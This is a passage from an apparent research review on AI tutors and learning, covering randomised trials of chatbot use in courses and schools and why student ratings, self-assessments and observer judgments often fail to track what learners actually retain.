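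Students in the model delegate when the AI's essay is good enough compared with the one they would have written. The more a student values knowledge for its own sake, the better the AI's essay has to be before they delegate. One student can therefore use an assistant to learn while another has the same assistant write the essay. In the model, better AI writing also gives more students a reason to delegate, even if the AI's explanations improve as well.

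### Steering students away from the answer

Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye randomly changed how 583 students in 12 analytics courses used AI, rather than comparing people who had chosen their own way of using it. *The Answer Machine*, a review on the Humanitarians AI blog, gives the main results of their paper, *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026).

Students practised with a search engine, standard ChatGPT or a guided version of ChatGPT. The guided version had about 200 words of extra instructions to break the problem down, supply background knowledge and withhold the final answer. Compared with the search-engine group, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice but 4.18 points lower on a pen-and-paper exam. Students with the guided version scored 9.23 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group and still had an advantage weeks later. Both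 versions used the same model, so the 13-point gap between their exam results came from how the model responded and what students did as a result.

According to the review, each extra minute of practice with the guided version was associated with about 4.3 more points on the exam, while extra time with standard ChatGPT was associated with no detectable improvement. Students who already knew more of the course material also benefited more from the guided version. A hint has to connect to something the student knows, so a reply that helps one student may not help a weaker classmate.

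Students rated the guided version as more useful and more valuable for learning, but used standard ChatGPT 12.9% more often. A developer who went by usage instead of ratings would have picked standard ChatGPT, which taught less than either the guided version or a search engine.

Contractor and Reyes reviewed six other experiments in which learners used the same AI tool but were randomly assigned different guidance or restrictions on how to use it. In four, the intervention raised later test scores. In the Turkish trial, students who used the guarded tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used the plain chat. Requiring students to take notes raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD, written guidance on how to use the AI by 0.22 SD, and a structured sequence of prompts by 0.78 SD. In the other two experiments, a tutor designed to guide students taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT did, and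 written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

Pasting less is not enough if students don't replace it with their own work. These experiments also mostly compare one way of using AI with another, so they don't show that the better way beats working without AI. In the Turkish trial, students who used AI the better way did only as well as those who worked without it.

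### Trials in which AI raised learning

On average, experiments with AI have found gains. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 studies and found an average effect on learning of +0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. They left out their own experiment, in which ordinary chatbots also raised scores. The loss in the Turkish trial was also 0.19 SD.

The margin of error applies to the average, not to how much the effect varies between studies. One trial can show a clear loss even when the average is well above zero. Contractor and Reyes also warn that many studies test restricted or customised AI systems, while most students use ordinary chatbots. The average is good evidence that AI can help people learn, but it poorly predicts how a particular answer will affect learning.

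Students may also use AI differently at home, unsupervised by researchers. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. Students began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in the results of those who had started with changes among those who hadn't yet. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework time fell by 30%. Within six months, scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on high-stakes entrance exams also fell, although the full loss took about two years to emerge.

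Students decided for themselves when to start using AI, and some may have done so because they were already losing interest in school. But Contractor and Reyes report that the exam losses were concentrated among the AI users who finished their homework fastest. Those who spent as long on it as students without AI did equally well in the exams.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a study of an American mathematics platform, also links spending less time on problems with learning less. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that by the end of 2025, high-school students were spending 31% less time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than before ChatGPT. Students who practised on the platform before a supervised college placement test had typically got about 80% of these problems right, but that fell to about 60%. They spent about as long as before on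 graphing problems, which are awkward to give to an AI, and did no worse on them.

Teachers can build AI into a course so that students still do the work themselves. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let university instructors design their own AI tools, with technical support from the research team. The co-authors include Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial. The trial involved about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or wait a term.

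They measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. They compared each class's results with its results in earlier terms. Results improved more in the classes with the new tools, by 0.32 SD when every student counted equally and 0.26 SD when every class did. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect could be close to zero or above half an SD.

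The instructors built 33 types of tool, including coaches that asked questions, simulated business clients to interview and endless practice problems for exams. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. This requirement may explain the gain, but the trial was too small to separate the effects of different tools. Some of the improvement may also have come from instructors thinking harder about their courses. Not every tool worked as planned, and one instructor rewrote a prompt several times but still couldn't stop the AI from giving answers away.

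The students' course evaluations did not reflect the improvement. Satisfaction changed by about −0.1 SD, which is within the margin of error. An anonymous survey in the classes with AI was much more favourable, with 16 students saying the AI had improved their educational experience for every one who said it had made it worse. However, fewer than half of the students answered the survey, and it did not include the control classes, which had no AI tools to judge. An administrator could have concluded from the evaluations that the tools had no effect, or from the survey that they were very successful.

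### A tutor that lowered grades

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of an AI assistant that the University of Maryland had built for its courses. The university planned to offer it to all 40,000 students, but the provost first asked a researcher, Jing Liu, to study it. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, in subjects from English to biology.

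*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the 2,379 students. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, about twice the loss in the Turkish study. It also lowered participation in the university's online learning system by 0.90 SD. The estimated grade losses were larger among students who were the first in their families to go to university.

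This is evidence that adding an AI tutor to a course can make results worse, but it is much weaker evidence that the tutor's answers were bad for learning. The 0.37 SD loss is the effect of having access to the tutor, so it is an average over students who used it and students who didn't. If a quarter of the students had used it, and the whole loss had come from reading its answers, users would have lost an average of about 1.5 SD, nearly eight times the loss in the Turkish study. The fewer students used the tutor, the less plausible it is that its answers alone caused the loss.

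The fall in participation suggests another way the tutor could have reduced learning. Liu, Sweet and colleagues think it may have displaced existing learning activities. A student might stop reading the discussion board because the tutor is always available, and then rarely use the tutor either. Professors with the assistant might also have posted less material or answered fewer questions. In either case, students could learn less without reading any AI answers. Some of the drop could also come from how participation was measured, if students did the same work in the tutor that they used to do in the learning system.

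Final grades are also a less direct measure of learning than an unaided test. They can include homework that students did with AI, and professors may mark to different standards. With only 30 professors, a few strict markers in one group could noticeably affect the result.

Li, Bray and colleagues attribute the success of the 19-university trial to tools that instructors designed for their own classes, whereas the Maryland assistant was a university-wide product. That may explain the contrast between the two trials, but they also differed in their courses, their measures of learning and how their instructors came to take part, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

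Someone who rated the Maryland tutor's conversations might have fairly judged every reply accurate and patient. The ratings would still have missed the students who never opened the tutor and the discussions that no longer took place, because neither appears in a conversation log.

### Rating a response without the learner

Suppose a teacher has to choose between the full garden solution and the hint, and that researchers have somehow established what each does to unaided test scores, compared with practising from a textbook. The full solution raises the scores of students who try the problem first by 8 points and lowers those of students who copy it by 6. The hint is gentler in both directions. It raises the scores of students who would have tried anyway by 4 points, and those of would-be copiers by 1, since many of them give up. If p is the share of students who try first, the average effects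 are

full solution: 8p − 6(1 − p) = 14p − 6

hint: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1

The full solution and the hint score equally when p, the share of students who try first, is about 0.64. In a class where three-quarters of the students try first, the full solution is better, at 4.5 points against 3.25, while in a class where half do, the hint is better, at 2.5 points against 1. These numbers are invented, but any figures in which copying does harm and studying does good will produce a similar problem, in which a teacher's choice between the same two replies can be right for one class and wrong for another.

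Reading the replies more carefully would not solve this, because p describes the students. Asking more teachers would not solve it either, because they may all have the same kind of student in mind.

The response does influence what students do with it. Copying is easy when a reply opens with the equation and a little harder when it asks for an attempt first. A rater can reasonably mark a tutor down for giving away the crucial step before a student has tried. The steering experiments suggest that this judgment would be right more often than not, but it would be wrong for a student who has been stuck for half an hour and needs to see how the equation works, or for one who lacks the background to understand a hint.

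A rater can sometimes tell from the prompt which of these students is asking. If the prompt includes a failed attempt, the student has probably already put in some effort, and explaining the failed step is unlikely to replace that effort. If the prompt is only a pasted question, the student might copy the answer, use it to check a finished solution, or study it as an example before trying the next problem.

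## Can learners tell from their own experience?

Unlike any other rater, the student who asked for the garden solution knows whether they tried the problem first, which step confused them, and whether they read the solution or only copied it. If any rating could reveal a learning loss without a test, it would probably be the learner's own.

Students can't observe what they will remember next week, so they have to infer it from how studying feels. An AI answer can change that feeling without changing what they learn.

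### How people judge their own learning

People judge how well they know something largely by how easy it is to follow, how clear it seems and how familiar it looks. Psychologists call this ease fluency. It is often a reasonable clue, because things people know well usually feel easy, but it misleads when the ease has another cause. The full garden solution may feel easy because of how it is explained, even to a student who can't factor a quadratic.

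*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies several older findings to AI tutors. Bjork and Bjork (2011) distinguish retrieval strength (how readily something comes to mind now) from storage strength (how firmly it is established in memory). Students confuse the two and choose comfortable methods that don't work well. Just after reading the garden solution, a student could probably recite most of it, but that is a poor predictor of what they will remember the following week. Koriat and Bjork (2005) found that learners were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent.

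A hint can also lead students to underestimate how much they are learning. A student who spends ten minutes writing wrong equations may remember the right one for longer because they had to search for it. But if someone asks during those ten minutes how much they are learning, they can only report that they are stuck.

The paper uses these findings to describe a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which the features that earn an AI tutor high ratings may make it worse at teaching. Immediate answers, for example, please students but cut short their thinking. This prediction comes from research on memory and needs to be tested directly on AI tutors.

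The students with the most to lose may also be the worst judges of their own learning. The paper cites Kruger and Dunning (1999), who found that students in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because if everyone guessed that they were slightly above average, the lowest scorers would overestimate themselves most without being any worse at guessing. Either way, a weak student's rating would give a developer little warning that AI answers were reducing learning.

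### Precedents from human teaching

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared classes in which students took an active part with lectures by experienced, highly rated lecturers, in large introductory physics courses at Harvard. Each student took a class of both kinds. The researchers assigned students at random, kept the content and handouts identical, and had the instructor avoid promoting either method. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less.

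After the lectures, students agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. They also enjoyed the lectures more and rated the instructor as more effective. A university that used these ratings to choose between the two methods would have picked the one that taught less. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results.

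Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, advise teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. They expect the pattern to hold beyond Harvard and beyond physics, because the psychology behind it is not specific to either. They also think students can come to see the value of active classes on their own over a semester. If so, an early rating would be more misleading than a late one.

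However, effort does not always lower ratings. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with the same four questions (on enjoyment, learning, the instructor, and whether all courses should be like this), medical students preferred the active session on every one. The researchers suggest that students who already have a degree may be better at judging their own learning, though the subject matter could also explain the difference.

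How the teacher runs the class may also matter. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The study links the gap to how instructors guided the activities. If the same applies to AI, a tutor that gives hints could earn good or bad ratings depending on how it responds when a student is stuck. This may be why students in the Turkish trial rated the guarded tutor's practice as more useful.

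Universities have collected student ratings of teachers for decades, so researchers can check them against exam results. They usually compare many sections of one course, each with its own teacher, to see whether students in the sections with higher ratings also learn more. Early reviews of such studies found small to moderate correlations. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed the studies in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (discussed in Inglis's talk *Evidence in Education*) and concluded that small samples and publication bias had produced the correlations. Large studies showed little or no relationship, and their updated analysis found no significant correlation between ratings and learning.

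Before correction for the effect of small studies, the average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.30 in studies that ignored differences in students' prior ability and 0.12 in studies that adjusted for them. Even a correlation of 0.12 would mean ratings explained only about 1.4% of the variation in learning between sections. But two teachers of the same course may differ less than a chatbot and a textbook do, so ratings could still detect larger differences.

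Inglis's main example is closer to an AI explanation. Lara Alcock, at Loughborough University, designed e-Proofs to help students follow mathematical proofs. The e-Proofs used graphics and a recording of the lecturer explaining each line. Students gave them an average of 25.5 out of 32 on a feedback form with eight statements. Colleagues who observed students using them were also positive. After an expert review and an interview, the funding body JISC awarded Loughborough £80,000 to develop more.

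Somali Roy then tested e-Proofs for a doctorate. In one experiment, 49 undergraduates spent 15 minutes studying a proof, either as an e-Proof or as the same text without audio or graphics. They took a comprehension test straight afterwards and again two weeks later. The students who studied the e-Proof retained less. Inglis argues that students benefit from having to construct their own explanations, and that the e-Proofs had done this for them.

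Forty-nine students is a small sample, although Inglis describes the evidence against e-Proofs as robust. The feedback form could not reveal the problem, because it asked students to rate only e-Proofs and not a plain page of text. One student praised e-Proofs in comparison with copying from the board, and they may well have been better than that. A thumbs-up on an AI answer has the same weakness, since the student has usually not studied the same problem in any other way.

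### When students rate AI help

Before chatbots were common, researchers had found that people could prefer one kind of AI help and do better with another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge from photographs whether plates of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time and explained it by either listing the ingredients it had recognised or showing four similar plates. Sixty-five people used both versions.

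Most participants (63%) preferred the ingredient list, and 68% found it more helpful. When the AI's advice was right, people did about equally well with either explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% with the ingredient list. In a separate experiment, people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own, and most preferred the similar plates, so the task affected which explanation they liked. Neither experiment tested what people had learned about fat once the AI was removed, so these results only cover assisted performance.

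*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared people's ratings of their own understanding with graded answers. The study randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to one of four chatbots. The plain chatbot gave a full answer. Another asked users to explain its answer in their own words, a third challenged them with counterarguments and common misconceptions, and the last gave hints and held back the solution until they had attempted a step.

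Participants spent a few minutes with the chatbot learning an academic concept, and 10 to 15 minutes solving a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

On the concept task, people with the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on average but had the lowest grades, averaging 1.90 out of 3. People who had to explain the answer back gave themselves the lowest rating, 4.32, and scored 2.36. On the puzzle, the plain chatbot group again had the lowest grades, averaging 1.40 out of 4, while the group with hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher.

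With only about 21 people per group, much of this could be due to chance. The hint group's advantage on the puzzle is the only clearly significant difference in grades between the plain chatbot and another design. None of the differences on the concept task was significant, including the one between 1.90 and 2.36. The paper does not report a clear separate test of perceived understanding, so the gap between 4.65 and 4.32 may also be noise. The plain chatbot also gave longer answers, and the other versions offered summaries and quizzes. Participants answered the questions right after each task, so the study can't show whether their understanding lasted.

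The participants also rated how much they trusted the chatbot and what it was like to use. Neither rating differed significantly between the four designs. In groups of this size, ratings could differ by half a standard deviation without reaching significance. But people with hints did more than one standard deviation better on the puzzle than people with the plain chatbot, and if the ratings had closely followed this difference, they would probably have differed significantly too. Someone choosing a design based on these ratings would have had no reason to avoid the plain chatbot.

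Learners can also prefer one kind of help but gain more confidence from another. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) followed 12 students in a second-year computing course at the University of Victoria in Canada. Each student studied three topics in separate sessions, one with a human tutor, one with animated diagrams of algorithms, and one with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Students' belief in their own ability rose more after using Copilot than after seeing the tutor, but their quiz results were highest with the tutor and lowest with Copilot.

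Yet when the students ranked the three kinds of help at the end, they put the tutor first, then Copilot, then the diagrams. The tutor was the best option, though the students' confidence had not reflected this. The quizzes they took after each session may have shown them what they didn't know. But the tutor was also one of the researchers and had sat with them in person, so some may have ranked the tutor first out of politeness. The study had only twelve students, which is too few to settle any of this.

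### The reading study in English schools

A much larger experiment let each pupil compare AI with a familiar way of studying. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) worked with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England, and analysed results for 344. The researchers were from Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research. Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes studying each of two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis.

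All 344 pupils studied one passage with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For the other passage, 184 took notes without AI, while 160 could both take notes and use the chatbot. All the pupils rated each activity as soon as they finished it and took an unannounced test three days later.

| | Chatbot | Notes | Difference (notes minus chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, out of 12 | 4.00 | 4.89 | 0.38 SD |
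| Factual questions, out of 20 | 8.83 | 10.80 | 0.44 SD |
| Free recall, out of 50 | 4.32 | 5.36 | 0.21 SD |

(The SDs here measure the spread of the differences between each pupil's two scores, so they are not directly comparable with those in trials that compare separate groups.)

Pupils who used both methods scored lower with the chatbot than with note-taking, but rated the chatbot 0.41 points more helpful on a five-point scale. They also enjoyed it more, found it easier and reported making less effort. When asked which they preferred, 42% chose the chatbot and 27% chose notes, while the rest had no preference or were unsure.

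The pupils who could combine notes with the chatbot were better judges of what helped them learn. Half preferred the combination, while only 16% preferred the chatbot alone, and they scored slightly higher with the combination on comprehension and factual questions. Half of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot alone were that it did the work for them. Some pupils evidently knew that they were saving effort, but they may not have known how much less they would learn.

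Pupils who called the chatbot helpful may have been right. Hofman, in *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, points out that pupils often asked about things the passages didn't cover. One pupil reading about apartheid, for example, asked about Nelson Mandela's life. The test covered only the passages, so it would have missed anything pupils learned this way. The study also had no group that simply read the text, so the chatbot may have been better than reading alone but worse than taking notes.

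Pupils also rated how well they thought they had done. The average difference between the chatbot and notes was 0.00 points, with a margin of error of 0.14 points in either direction, which rules out anything more than a small difference. The same pupils thought the chatbot was more helpful, but did not think they had done any better with it. Neither rating matched the test results.

Timing could explain part of this. Pupils rated their own performance before they had time to forget anything. They may have understood both passages equally well that day and later forgotten more of the one they had studied with the chatbot. If so, their ratings would have been accurate that day but would not have predicted their test results.

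### When AI helped and students did not notice

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI raised learning but not students' ratings of their own knowledge. Just before the first test, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 (knew nothing) to 10 (expert). Those who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the test but rated their knowledge 0.10 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Forgetting can't explain this mismatch, because the test came straight after the study period. Students allowed to use AI also enjoyed the task more, by 0.58 points on a ten-point scale, but felt no more skilled or effective. Of those who used AI, 88% called it somewhat or very helpful.

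The knowledge scale could detect other changes. In the control group, the average rating rose from 1.56 before studying to 4.79 afterwards, while the share of correct test answers rose from 30.6% to 56.3%, or about one-eighth of a point on the scale for each percentage point on the test. At that rate, the 7.2-point test advantage from AI should have raised self-rated knowledge by about 0.9.

A week later, control students rated their knowledge nearly one point lower, and their test scores had fallen by 7 percentage points. This comparison is rougher because the questions were different, but the ratio of the rating change to the score change is similar. At that point, the AI group rated its knowledge 0.22 points higher than the control group did. Its 3.9-percentage-point advantage on the test would correspond to a rating difference of about 0.5 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to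 distinguish a difference of that size from zero.

Students may have inferred how much they knew from simple rules rather than sensing it directly. Someone who has just studied for 35 minutes can assume that they know more than before, and someone who hasn't looked at a topic for a week can assume that they have forgotten some of it. Students have no equally simple rule for how much they know after using AI. Most of them recognised this in general terms. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning in college, 69% of the students who named any effect gave both a benefit and a harm.

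Students also underreported what they had used the AI for. Chat logs showed that 29% of those allowed to use it did so to draft text, but only 17% reported this in the survey. The gap was smaller for explanations, which 56% used it for according to the logs and 46% reported. Asking learners on a rating form whether they had done the work themselves would therefore miss some who hadn't.

At the end of the second session, students estimated how many of the ten test questions they had answered correctly, and how many they would have got right in the other condition. Those in the control group thought AI would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the actual effect of 3.9. Students who had access to AI estimated a gain of only 3.0 points. Contractor and Reyes take this as a sign that access to AI made students' expectations more accurate.

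That may be right, but an estimate of 3.0 does not show that students could detect the benefit. About 30% of them hadn't used AI and had good reason to predict no effect. Someone who had used it and noticed no difference would also answer near zero, which happened to be nearly correct. If AI had lowered their scores by 6 points, the same answer would have looked like a failure to notice a loss.

Other answers suggest limited insight. The students who had been allowed to use AI still expected it to raise other people's scores by 11.2 points. Both groups also underestimated their own results on the test they had just finished, guessing that they had got 37% or 38% of the questions right when the average was 51%.

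Experience doesn't always correct people's expectations either. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. After using the tools, the developers still believed they had worked about 20% faster, but they had worked 19% slower. The study measured speed, which people might expect to be easier to judge than learning.

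### Biased or insensitive?

Learner ratings can fail to reveal a loss in two ways. They may be biased, which means that students rate AI help higher than it deserves, whatever they learn from it. Or they may be insensitive, which means that the ratings barely change when learning does. A simple model separates the two:

rating gap = s × learning gap + b

The learning gap is how much more students learn with AI than without it, and the rating gap is how much higher they rate AI, both in standard deviations (SD). The sensitivity, s, would be 1 for a rating that tracked learning perfectly, and the bias, b, is the rating advantage AI gets regardless of learning. Suppose one AI tool raises learning by 0.3 SD and another lowers it by 0.2 SD. With a bias of 0.4, the rating gaps would be as follows.

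| Type of rating | Rating gap when AI raises learning | Rating gap when AI lowers learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (s = 1, b = 0) | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Biased but sensitive (s = 1, b = 0.4) | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Insensitive (s = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Biased and insensitive (s = 0, b = 0.4) | +0.4 | +0.4 |

If AI lowers learning in a study but students report no difference, that study alone can't establish why. The students may be insensitive to the loss, or they may have sensed that they learned less but had a bias toward AI that cancelled this out in their reports. Either explanation could apply to the pupils in the English reading study when they rated their own performance.

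Contractor and Reyes's result helps separate insensitivity from bias because AI raised learning in their study. If students had been sensitive but biased toward AI, the bias would have added to the real gain and they would have rated their knowledge clearly higher, but they did not. A rating gap of zero in both studies requires both sensitivity (s) and bias (b) to be zero. The studies used different questions, students and alternatives to AI, so this suggests but does not prove that insensitivity is the main problem when students judge their own knowledge. The survey answers in the Turkish trial are consistent with this, since the plain-chat group did not report learning significantly less than the control group.

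There is more evidence of bias when students judge the tool. In the reading study, pupils rated the chatbot as more helpful although they scored lower with it. An unbiased rating that was at all sensitive to learning would not have favoured the chatbot. Hofman's point about untested learning weakens this evidence but doesn't remove it. The physics students at Harvard favoured lectures even when rating their own learning, so insensitivity to learning doesn't fully explain their ratings.

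Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that learners' ratings can depend on the question asked, even within one class. They randomly assigned tutorial groups either to take part in an experiment and analyse their own data, or to hear about the experiment and analyse existing data. Students in the active version had more knowledge and more confidence, but their evaluations and satisfaction were no higher. With 39 students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Still, the group that knew more was also more confident, so learners' judgments can sometimes be useful.

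For a developer choosing between two AI tutors, the source of the bias matters as much as its size. If students simply like AI, both tutors' ratings rise equally and the comparison is unaffected. If they prefer whatever is easier, a tutor that gives full answers gains more than one that gives hints, and the ratings could favour the tutor that teaches less. The results so far are mixed. In the guided-ChatGPT experiment by Li, Liu and Ye, students rated the guided version as more useful, and it also taught them more. With the physics lectures and e-Proofs, students approved of something easier that taught them less.

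A better test would have AI raise learning for some students and lower it for others, while asking everyone the same questions. Researchers could give students the full garden solution, require a random half of them to try the problem first, and give a third group a textbook instead. If the solution helped students who tried first and harmed those who didn't, compared with the textbook, sensitive ratings would differ between the two solution groups, while biased but insensitive ratings would favour the solution equally in both. Trying first also makes studying feel harder, so researchers would need another comparison that changes the ease of reading without changing learning, perhaps by giving some students the same solution in a clearer layout.

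Researchers would also need a benchmark, such as a group that studies the textbook for 20 minutes instead of 35. If this group's self-rated knowledge fell in line with its test scores, but ratings did not fall after a similar loss caused by AI, the failure to notice would be specific to AI. If ratings fell in neither case, the self-rating question would be too crude to detect learning differences of that size from any cause.

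Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a 0.2 SD difference in test scores takes about 392 students per group, and answers to a single survey question are noisier than test scores. If half of the variation in the answers is noise, a real 0.2 SD difference shrinks to 0.14 SD, and the trial needs about 784 students per group. Companies with millions of users can easily collect that many ratings. More ratings would average out the noise but would not change s or b.

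## Can outside observers tell from the conversation?

If students can't sense how much an AI answer has taught them, a developer could ask someone else, such as a teacher. She already knows how to factor a quadratic, so finding the garden solution easy to follow shouldn't give her a false sense of progress. She also isn't under pressure to finish the homework, and she has probably seen many students appear to understand an explanation and then fail the test.

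An outside observer also has much less information than the student. She sees only the words the student and the AI exchanged, and has to infer the rest.

### What a transcript shows and hides

Outside raters are probably best at finding errors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors that prepared students for the GRE, an American admission test for postgraduate courses. Expert human tutors compared lesson plans without knowing which AI tutor had written them, and judged the practice problems in each plan. Students using the same AI tutors could press a button to dispute an answer. The AI tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred also tended to receive fewer disputes (rank correlation 0.77 across 11 tutors). A dispute isn't proof of an error, but the experts and students seem to have noticed some of the same faults.

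Raters can still miss errors. In a study described in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), teaching assistants ranked explanations of bugs in 30 beginners' programs, again without knowing who had written them. Explanations by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, ranked about as high as the best teaching assistant's. Two experienced instructors then checked the GPT-3.5 explanations and found at least one incorrect statement in half of them. Current models make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer for raters to miss.

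A rater can also tell from the text whether a reply gives away the answer, tells the student what to do next, or has a tone that would put off a 14-year-old. But learning depends on at least three things that mostly aren't in the text.

A conversation may not show what the student already knew. Suppose a student writes "I don't get it" under the garden problem. He may not know that area is length times width, or he may have the equation and be stuck on the factoring, and each calls for a different reply. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*. They asked people with teaching experience to compare human and AI tutors, but did not show them the student's first, incorrect solution. The AI tutor either continued from the last correct step in that solution or, if it recognised none of it, started again. On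 a scale from −5 (all five raters preferred the human) to +5 (all five preferred the AI), the AI tutor averaged +1.42 for engagement when it continued from the student's work and −0.84 when it started again. The researchers suspect that raters saw no reason to start again and thought the tutor was failing to engage with the student. Starting again may have been the right decision, but the raters couldn't check this without seeing the student's solution.

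A transcript also doesn't show most of the student's effort. During a twenty-minute gap between messages, the student could be doing algebra on paper or eating dinner. Some students don't read the reply. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a university English course in which students received AI comments on grammar. They viewed 19,470 of the 144,790 comments, or about 13%. Anyone scoring a random sample of the comments would mostly have scored text that no student had seen.

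Some of this behaviour leaves evidence that a rater could use. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* compared two versions of an AI tutor for a programming course, which ran a year apart. GPT-4.1 scored both against a teaching rubric, and they scored similarly. For example, 89% of the older version's messages gave good guidance, compared with 90% of the newer version's. GPT-4.1 then compared each message with the student's next submission. Depending on the assignment, students acted on 64% to 74% of the sentences in the older version's feedback and 81% to 86% of those in the newer version's. Different students used each version, so differences between the students may explain some of the gap. Acting on feedback also doesn't show that a student could do the task without help.

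Finally, the transcript ends before the student has to work alone. Chen, Haldar and colleagues summarise a trial by Zhou and colleagues with 257 programming students, half of whom received GPT-4's explanations of their compiler errors for the first part of each module. While they had the explanations, these students submitted better programs and got stuck less often, so the tool would have looked effective to anyone reading the logs. When the researchers withdrew the explanations for the rest of the module, almost all of the advantage disappeared. These students did no worse than the others, so the explanations had not reduced their learning, but the logs from the first part would have looked much the same if they had.

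### Judges who agreed with one another

Experienced teachers might recognise good teaching from small signs, as a doctor sometimes recognises an illness from the way a patient walks in. Researchers have tested this idea on human teachers, whose effect on pupils' test scores they can estimate from several years of school records.

*Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?* (Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioğlu, 2011) reports three experiments in which judges watched clips of teachers whose record of raising pupils' scores the researchers already knew. The first used short clips of seven maths teachers in California, and the other two used clips of eight teachers in Tennessee. All of them taught pupils aged roughly 8 to 11. The researchers chose teachers with very different records, which made the task easier than it would be in an ordinary school. In each of the previous three years,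 four of the Tennessee teachers had pupils whose gains were at least half a standard deviation above the district average, and the other four had pupils whose gains were at least that far below it.

The judges came from a range of backgrounds. Some went by intuition and others used an established observation rubric. They largely agreed with one another about which teachers were good, but they did no better than chance at identifying the good ones.

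The two imaginary teachers, with their kappa of 0.69, illustrated that judges can agree with each other without making accurate predictions. The same thing happened here with real judges and real test scores. More judges probably wouldn't have helped. If most people share a wrong or irrelevant idea of what a good teacher looks like, a larger panel will express that idea with more confidence.

Strong and colleagues conclude that judges, however experienced, cannot identify successful teachers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 15 teachers. If two or three of the effective ones happened to come across badly in their clips, every judge would have made the same mistakes, and the experiments would have produced this result even if observers can usually identify effective teachers. The clips also lasted only a few minutes, which may be too short to show a teacher's best quality.

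However, some items on the established rubric did predict pupils' gains, even though the judges' overall verdicts did not. These items concerned what the teacher did to instruct the class. Gargani and Strong later built a short rubric around this finding. The judges may have looked at the right behaviour in the clips but based their verdicts on something else.

### Trained observers and thousands of lessons

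The Measures of Effective Teaching project was a far larger test. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began funding it in 2009 with more than $45 million. The project collected over 20,000 videos of lessons, and trained observers scored them with established rubrics. The researchers compared each teacher's scores with the teacher's "value added", an estimate of how much more or less the teacher's pupils gained than similar pupils elsewhere.

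The scores did predict gains, but weakly. In a 2013 analysis of three of the rubrics, for maths in the lower grades, the scores' correlations with pupils' gains in a single year were between 0.13 and 0.20. Those gains vary partly for reasons unrelated to teaching, such as a disruptive class or a bad day for the test, which no observer could have predicted. Correlations with an estimate of the teacher's lasting effectiveness, which removes this yearly noise, were between 0.19 and 0.28. In an earlier analysis that included a fourth rubric, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.34.

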